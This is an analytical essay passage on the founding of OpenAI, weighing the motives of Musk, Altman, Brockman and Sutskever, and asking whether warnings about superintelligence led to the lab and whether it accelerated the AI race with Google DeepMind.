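In private, Brockman also considered his own wealth, a motive that is not in the table. In notes from that September, quoted by Fortune (2026), he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" the founders' freedom to choose and "the economics". At the trial, he said his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

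These notes weaken the case that he refused Musk only on principle. They are much weaker evidence of his motives in 2015, when he joined a non-profit that had no shares to give him. In August 2018, according to Field, Altman told Musk that he did not expect to take any shares in the new company and was not "doing this for the money anyway". He testified that he still has no direct stake, only an indirect one through Y Combinator. Money is therefore a weaker explanation of Altman's conduct, though he may still have wanted power or prestige.

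OpenAI published longer extracts from Brockman's notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), after Musk's lawyers had quoted them selectively. During a call with Musk in September 2017, Sutskever suggested "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI" as the new company's mission. "Ex risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival, and "friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that is safe for people. Two years after the founding, Sutskever was still using the language of the warnings in private, and he used it to argue for a company loyal to its mission.

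In November, Brockman wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out". He and Sutskever preferred a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit, provided nobody had too much control over it. Their second choice was a well-funded non-profit, and their third was to leave and start again. They did not list joining Tesla as an option. They ranked independence from Musk above the surest source of money, which fits both a fear of his power and an ordinary wish to run their own laboratory. Brockman thought that converting the non-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", and Sutskever felt that they should not push him out.

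Brockman told the court that his journal was a stream of thoughts that sometimes contradicted one another. A single line from it may record a passing mood more than a settled aim.

The same caution applies to some undated notes that Musk's side has publicized much less. The writer discusses "race dynamics" with Hassabis, concludes "gotta get there first", and wants OpenAI's leaders to become "increasingly kings of this industry", adding that "Being the Kings of AI is not so bad". PC Gamer, which found the notes in a filing of 6 January 2026, attributes them to Altman but does not explain why. They may well be Brockman's, since the clipped phrases resemble his journal, which Musk's lawyers were quoting in court papers that month. Some of the lines may record what different people said in a conversation.

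They are the frankest statement of rivalry in the published documents, whoever wrote them. The writer also says of OpenAI, "The grand upside is I want it". But he mentions that Musk has "now given it to us", so he was probably writing after the 2017 negotiations collapsed. His words can't show that Altman, or anyone else, started OpenAI to be a king.

### Tesla and the wish to slow Hassabis down

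Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, which would have immediately given it a budget of $1 billion. On 31 January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI to work at Tesla, argued for the merger. He thought that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete, and that if it kept publishing research anyway, it might make things worse by helping Google for free. Tesla's car sales, he argued, could pay for AI on Google's scale. Musk agreed that Tesla was the only hope of a counterweight to Google, though he thought the chance of success was small but not zero.

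The Tesla plan was a reasonable way to build a strong competitor to Google, but it was a poor protection against concentrated power, because Tesla was a car company with a duty to its shareholders and Musk ran it. He chose a strong laboratory over one that nobody dominated when he could not have both.

Musk left the board in February. Around then Shivon Zilis, who worked for him and acted as his link to OpenAI, asked him by text whether to stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing". He told her to stay "close and friendly", but said he would try to move three or four of its people to Tesla. He added that OpenAI had little chance of being "a serious force" if he concentrated on AI at Tesla.

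This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Musk simply wanted to balance Google. If he had wanted Google to face as many strong laboratories as possible, he would have left OpenAI's staff alone. He could argue that one strong competitor is better than two weak ones, but he would have controlled the strong one himself.

In a message that PC Gamer dates to 16 February, Zilis also wrote that there was "a very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down". She thought it would be irresponsible not to find a way to slow him, and believed that Musk had more influence over Hassabis than he realised. Musk doubted that he could slow Hassabis "in a meaningful way" and suggested to Zilis that they talk by phone that night.

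Someone afraid of losing control of AI would want to slow it down, but Zilis was talking only about slowing down Hassabis. A general slowdown would also have applied to Tesla and OpenAI. In another email she suggested that Musk find a way to recruit Hassabis. She considered him amoral rather than immoral and thought Musk might improve him, so for her, part of the problem was whom he worked for. Zilis was not a founder, and her messages are evidence of her own fears. Musk's reply shows only that he questioned whether her idea would work and did not object to its aim.

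In November 2018 Musk wrote to Gabe Newell, the head of the games company Valve, that he had lost confidence that OpenAI could be an effective counterweight. He hoped that Tesla had at least "a dark horse chance to keep Google honest". That is a more modest aim than beating Google, and Musk had no obvious need to make himself look good to Newell.

A month later Musk told OpenAI's leaders that without dramatic change its chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis," he wrote. Then he compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he called hopelessly behind SpaceX. That comparison is about who is winning, since Blue Origin did not threaten humanity and SpaceX did not need to balance it. Altman answered in the same spirit, "None of us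 want to be Bezos here!" Musk seems not to have noticed that he was moving between two subjects, fear for humanity and contempt for people who lose.

### The same argument again in 2023

Musk announced xAI in July 2023. He said that AGI now looked certain to happen, so the choice was to be "a spectator or a participant", and a spectator could do little to influence the outcome. According to *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023), he did not want a "unipolar world where one company dominates in AI". Altman had made almost exactly this argument in his first email to Musk about a laboratory, in May 2015.

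The argument for starting a laboratory as a counterweight to Google was weaker by 2023. Google already had strong competitors in OpenAI and Anthropic, so another laboratory would do less to balance the field and would add more competition. Musk also said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, which he had helped to found as a counterweight.

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. OpenAI dates the start of xAI to the same month. Musk may have wanted a pause but expected the other laboratories to refuse, and so prepared to compete without one. A pause would also have given a newcomer like xAI time to catch up.

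Musk had a new concern about power by May 2023, when he told Altman he feared that Microsoft, by then OpenAI's main investor, would have "de facto control over AGI". Altman gave the jury a simpler explanation, that Musk became jealous as OpenAI succeeded and tried to beat it down while starting a competitor, though Altman had a strong motive to describe him that way. A fear of concentrated power can explain why Musk opposed Google in 2015 and Microsoft in 2023, but not why every remedy he proposed from 2017 on was a company he would run himself: first the for-profit OpenAI, then Tesla and then xAI.

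## Would OpenAI have been founded without the warnings, and did it speed up the race?

OpenAI would probably not have existed in 2015 if nobody had ever warned about superintelligence. It is less clear that Bostrom's book and the public warnings of 2014 and 2015 were necessary, because Musk was already afraid of what Google might build. The evidence that OpenAI later made AI companies compete harder is stronger, although much of it is about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nearly seven years after its founding.

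### What OpenAI needed in order to start

Whether OpenAI would have been founded without the warnings depends on whether we remove only the book, speeches and blog posts of 2014 and 2015, or also the long discussion that preceded them. Yudkowsky had been writing about advanced AI since around 2000, and Hassabis had raised the danger with Musk in 2012. The table considers both cases. Its entries are judgements, since neither case can be tested.

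| What OpenAI needed | Without the warnings of 2014 and 2015 | Without the older arguments too |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's money and name | Probably available | Probably not available |
| Altman's initiative | Doubtful | Very doubtful |
| Sutskever's consent | Possible, if somebody recruited him as hard as Musk did | Less likely, because Musk would have had less reason to recruit him |
| Advances in deep learning | Unchanged | Almost unchanged |
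| Google's lead | Unchanged | Smaller, because DeepMind might not have found its early money |

Musk gave his own explanation for OpenAI in April 2016, when a journalist asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called fears like Musk's "hysterical". Musk told an aide by email that it was wise to approach AI with caution and make sure that no one company or person controlled it. "That is why we created OpenAI," he wrote. He expected a newspaper to print this, so he had reason to sound public-spirited. But he had tried to keep DeepMind from Google in 2013, before Bostrom's book came out, so he would probably have paid for a competitor even if he had never read the book.

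Other donors might have replaced Musk's money. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise only $100 million, and donors other than Musk eventually gave over $90 million. But some of that money also came from people worried about AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI safety, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. If OpenAI's roughly $135 million in donations includes this grant, Musk and Open Philanthropy gave about half of it. Musk's fame and his personal calls to recruits would have been harder to replace than his money.

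Altman had been excited about AI since he was a student, and he might have started an AI company even if he hadn't feared the technology. But he opened his first email to Musk about a laboratory by asking whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, which implies that he thought it could be dangerous. Without the warnings, he would have needed a different reason to start and a different way to interest Musk.

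Sutskever is harder to judge. Mallaby, as quoted in *Book review*, writes that one thing Sutskever loved about OpenAI was its respect for engineers, whom academics tend to look down on. That had nothing to do with the warnings. But Musk helped recruit him, and Musk probably did so in large part because he feared AI.

Deep learning would have advanced without the warnings, since its pioneers were not trying to prevent a catastrophe. But people who feared AI helped create Google's lead. Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to an early investor, and Musk may have drawn Larry Page's attention to the company. Without them, Google would still have had Google Brain and Geoffrey Hinton, but it might not have had DeepMind to buy.

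### What Altman said about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had certainly "got many of us interested in AGI" and had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window", the range of ideas that respectable people will discuss. He added that Yudkowsky "was critical in the decision to start openai" (post reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023).

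Altman was teasing Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had spent years warning people not to build AGI before they knew how to control it, so thanking him for speeding it up was close to an insult. Smoking Robot took the post as Altman's revenge, because in December Yudkowsky had more or less blamed Altman and his fellow developers for the coming end of humanity. According to DT Next, Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Alton's *The end is nigh* cites the phrase "critical in the decision" as a sign of Yudkowsky's influence. That is fair, but the phrase sounds much more respectful when quoted without the sentence about accelerating AGI.

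Altman's post can be accurate even if he was joking. He knew why he had started OpenAI, and he wrote the post a year before Musk sued, so he wasn't preparing a legal defence. His remark about DeepMind is also right. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, recalled in *DeepMind* (2022), a collection of excerpts from the company's podcast, that AGI had once been "lunatic fringe" and that researchers would roll their eyes and walk away when he mentioned it. An introduction to a rich investor was very valuable at that time.

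Altman did have something to gain by telling Yudkowsky, a critic, that he shared the responsibility. His wording is also vague about what Yudkowsky contributed. A reader could accept Yudkowsky's claim that AGI was possible and enormously important without accepting his claim that it would probably be deadly. Altman credits him with getting people interested in AGI and doesn't mention fear. So the post is good evidence that the discussion of superintelligence led to OpenAI, but weaker evidence that the founders started it because they were afraid.

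Others had already suggested that the warnings might have backfired in this way. In a 2021 interview, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy described the scientist Michael Nielsen's view that concern about AI among effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can, had helped bring about both DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger, whose foundation was one of OpenAI's largest donors, did not say that Nielsen was right, but he thought the possibility had received too little attention.

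### Would ambitious founders have found another reason?

When the founders' emails came out in 2024, people who discussed them online disagreed about how much the stated reasons mattered. One commenter guessed that Musk's complaint about Page was "interchangeable" with those he would have made about whoever was ahead. The commenter argued that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing there is and believe they can do it better than anyone else, so they will find some fault in the existing project that obliges them to start their own, and will rarely give serious thought to joining and improving it.

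This describes Musk's conduct fairly well from 2017 on, but less well in earlier years, because he invested in DeepMind and joined its oversight board before helping to found a competitor, although he also tried to buy DeepMind.

The argument also takes for granted that Musk and Altman saw AGI as more important than anything else. In 2015 many leading researchers thought it was too distant to bother with, and most of those who insisted it would decide humanity's future were also warning about it. Ambition can explain why Musk wanted a laboratory of his own, but not why he chose to work on AGI when he already had a rocket company.

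Even without the warnings, progress in deep learning might have convinced ambitious people to pursue AI, and by the end of the decade it probably would have. People didn't need to fear AI to work on it. Zuckerberg thought the fears were far-fetched and willingly spent money on AI. Hinton did have fears, but when Bostrom asked him why he did the research anyway, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

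Even without the warnings, another laboratory with AGI as its goal would probably have appeared within several years. But it is hard to see who would have founded a non-profit in 2015, funded by Musk and promising to share its work with the world, without believing that AGI in the wrong hands could be a disaster.

### The charge that OpenAI destroyed cooperation

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and ended a "nascent spirit of cooperation". He thought nobody involved had done anything else of comparable importance, so the net effect of their lives was their part in this harm "plus a rounding error".

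In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, an online discussion of his remarks, one reader asked what kind of cooperation OpenAI was supposed to have ruined. A critic of OpenAI replied with some concrete effects:

- The world had two leading AGI laboratories instead of one, and it is much harder to coordinate two.
- OpenAI had encouraged the belief that researchers ought to publish everything, so careful laboratories would come under pressure to share dangerous work.
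- OpenAI had published its work on GPT and on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as developers use more data and computing power. This attracted other developers and investors.

The critic conceded that more laboratories would plausibly have appeared anyway, and that somebody would eventually have published similar results. But the critic objected that OpenAI made both happen sooner, which left less time to work on control.

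Some cooperation existed that OpenAI's founding could have destroyed, such as the Puerto Rico meeting and DeepMind's oversight board, and Hassabis still hoped for a single team. In a chapter of his history called "Out of Eden", Mallaby writes that believers in a single project saw OpenAI's founding as "the Fall".

But none of this obliged any company to slow down. Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had not agreed to wait for DeepMind, and Musk had resented Hassabis since 2014. The spirit of cooperation existed mainly among the few people who already took superintelligence seriously, and even among them it was apparently weak enough for one new laboratory to destroy.

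The founders discussed the plan at dinner with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, so some critics are unfair to accuse Musk of acting before he had talked to anyone. But none of the known guests were from MIRI, so the people most likely to object to the whole idea may not have been there.

### Did DeepMind have a plan to slow down?

In June 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Hassabis had meant to build AGI first and then use Google's lead to work on safety, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*. Kokotajlo said that Musk, Altman and Sutskever created OpenAI because they didn't trust Hassabis with so much power, and that its founding wrecked Hassabis's plan.

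The plan would have let the leading laboratory stop to check its systems for about as long as its lead over the next laboratory and still finish first. With a two-year lead, it could spend two years on safety, but with a three-month lead it would have only three months. A competitor can therefore make the leader less safe by narrowing the gap, even if the competitor is careful.

Windows Central's report of the claim is confusing because its subheading says that Hassabis "planned to be an 'AGI dictator'", while the article itself describes a dictatorship as something OpenAI's founders feared. Kokotajlo also pointed to the emails from Musk's lawsuit, which are good evidence of what the founders feared about Hassabis but can't show what he intended.

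Hassabis's own words are better evidence. In March 2022 the podcast's presenter, Hannah Fry, asked him whether DeepMind had a responsibility to pause at some point, and he replied, "Potentially." In the excerpts printed in *DeepMind*, he says he had always imagined that in the "gray zone" shortly before AGI, it might be best to stop improving the systems' performance so that researchers could analyse them in minute detail and perhaps prove mathematically what their limits were. He wanted the world's best scientists to help, and had already talked to the mathematician Terence Tao about it.

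If Hassabis had "always" imagined this, the idea may well be older than OpenAI. Mallaby also reports that Hassabis occasionally talked about a secluded team of elite scientists. But "might" and "potentially" describe a hope more than a plan. People who commented on the excerpts asked whether he meant that only DeepMind would pause or that everyone would, and how he would recognise the gray zone in time. He had mentioned signs such as a truly original idea or a new scientific theory that held up, but AGI could arrive before those signs or too soon after them. If the safety work was so urgent, it is also unclear why it should wait for the signs to appear.

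The date weakens Kokotajlo's account, because Hassabis was still describing the pause more than six years after OpenAI's launch. The founding therefore cannot have ended the idea by itself.

Google might not have allowed a pause anyway. One commenter suspected that DeepMind's safety committee was a rubber stamp and that Google would ignore it once serious money was at stake. The commenter compared it with Facebook's promise to WhatsApp's founders that the service would never carry advertising, which it now does. Mallaby also describes tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who seemed rather short-sighted about AI. Google's founders understood AI's potential better but were no longer active enough to make up for this.

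This weakens Kokotajlo's argument but doesn't defeat it. Suppose, for illustration, that Google would have been two years ahead and that there was only a one-in-four chance it would have let DeepMind use that time. The expected gain would be six months of extra care, still twice as much as a guaranteed three-month pause.

Hassabis refused to sign the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause, although Google was then trying to catch up with OpenAI and might have gained from one. He told Mallaby that only the signatories would stop, and that chips and data centres would keep improving in the meantime. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he called for an American watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. A laboratory with a long lead can slow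 down by itself, but one with close competitors needs somebody to slow them all. His later position therefore fits the idea that he had once counted on a lead, though it doesn't prove that he would have used it well.

### Would there have been a race anyway?

Defenders of OpenAI reply that a race was coming with or without it. Microsoft and Baidu had bid for Hinton's team in 2012, and Facebook had offered more than Google for DeepMind. One reader in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* said they had long thought of AI as an out-of-control race in which nobody knew all the competitors, and asked whether OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3 in 2020 was really a different kind of escalation from DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016.

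This is a good reason to think Google would have had competitors without OpenAI, but a weaker reason to think they would have raced to build AGI. Facebook wanted AI researchers, but Zuckerberg apparently did not rank AI above virtual reality, and a company can want better products without trying to reach AGI first. OpenAI was a new competitor that was explicitly trying to reach AGI first.

Mallaby leans towards the view that the race was inevitable, partly because of competition between the United States and China. His reviewer is not persuaded, arguing that more hostile countries have cooperated on nuclear weapons and that Musk and Altman seem to have set off the race for reasons unrelated to China. The published emails from 2015 support the second point, since they are about Google and DeepMind. China still became a serious competitor. The Wire's review of the same book treats the emergence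 of the Chinese company DeepSeek as the sign that by 2025 the race had too many participants for anyone to govern. Any lead DeepMind held in 2015 might not have lasted until it was needed.

The defenders also point out that a single leader is dangerous too. Kokotajlo's version of the plan would have left everyone dependent on Hassabis's good judgement and Google's patience. OpenAI gave researchers, customers and governments an alternative, which is valuable if AI progresses slowly enough for them to use it.

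OpenAI also employed people who worked on the control problem, including Christiano, for several years. This counts in its favour if safety research needs access to the most advanced systems. But a critic in the same discussion answered that most of OpenAI's leading safety researchers had quit by 2021, and that they could probably have found jobs at DeepMind. If so, the founding mostly moved safety research from one laboratory to another. The researchers' method of training software on people's preferences also made models easier to sell as well as better behaved, and it later helped to turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT.

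A more unusual defence is that OpenAI gave the world more time between learning what AGI might look like and having it. OpenAI had much less money than DeepMind. If DeepMind had been the first to discover that larger language models kept getting better, it could have scaled them up faster. The argument depends on how long DeepMind would have taken to make the discovery.

### From the founding to ChatGPT, and then to Google

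Without OpenAI, DeepMind probably would have taken longer to build models like GPT, though this is an inference. Google researchers had invented and published the transformer, the neural network design that GPT uses, so the main idea was available to everyone. But according to *Book review*, DeepMind underestimated scaling laws in about 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". If the strongest competitor didn't believe in the approach, OpenAI very likely sped up its development, though nobody can say by how much.

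The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had a more accidental cause. According to the review, AI companies had until then seemed fairly cautious about releasing new models, and OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Amodei, Olah and others had founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, so the first major commercial contest in this field began between OpenAI and its own former staff. Anthropic already had a comparable system that it had not released, which suggests that the public would have seen one before long.

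Google's response is the best-documented link. About five months after ChatGPT caught on with the public, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". He said OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to speed up its work, which also ended DeepMind's long struggle for more independence. Google now puts pressure on OpenAI too. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* credits him in its headline with making OpenAI declare its own "code red".

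Musk, who founded xAI, and Sutskever, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, had also left OpenAI. These companies may not owe their existence to OpenAI, because Amodei, Musk and Sutskever all worked on AI or invested in it before OpenAI existed. But the three might well have ended up at fewer laboratories if they had not joined forces at OpenAI and then fallen out.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that all this made AI more dangerous. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled", and the hurried release is a clear example of competition leading to less care. But ChatGPT also brought the danger to public attention. In May 2023 Hassabis, Hinton and the leaders of the other big laboratories except Meta signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bostrom had described,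 without endorsing it, the argument that people prepare for a dangerous technology only once somebody is visibly building it. ChatGPT gave that argument some support, although by then less time was left to prepare.

### What evidence could change these answers?

The warnings would seem much less important to OpenAI's founding if it turned out that several other wealthy founders had planned AGI laboratories in 2014 or 2015 without having come across Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Hassabis. That would suggest ambition and deep learning were enough. A record of Altman planning such a laboratory before he read about the danger would support the same conclusion. Letters from the early donors would show whether they gave because of the danger, because of Musk or because they wanted a stake in an exciting field.

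The most useful evidence on whether OpenAI sped up the race is probably in Google's internal documents. A DeepMind document from before December 2015 that set out when to pause, for how long and with whose permission would make Kokotajlo's claim a serious charge rather than just a plausible story. A reply from Google's management refusing such a pause would greatly weaken the claim. Google's plans in the autumn of 2022 for its own chatbots matter too. If Google was going to release one within months, ChatGPT changed the timing only slightly, but if it meant to hold them back for years, OpenAI's effect on the race was very large.
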